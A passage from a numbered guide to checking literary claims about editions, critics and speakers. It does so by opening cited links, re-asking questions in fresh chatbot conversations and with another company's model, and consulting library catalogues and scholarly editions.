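3. Mark every claim about editions, critics and speakers. Open each link and look for the sentence that supports the claim.
4. For claims without support, ask a neutral question about the source several times in new conversations, then ask a model from another company. Treat a claim that keeps changing as invented, but don't accept one just because it stays the same.
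5. Look for any remaining edition or critic in a library catalogue, and for the reading itself in the textual notes of a scholarly edition.
6. If nothing turns up, leave the claim out and record the source of the reading as unknown.
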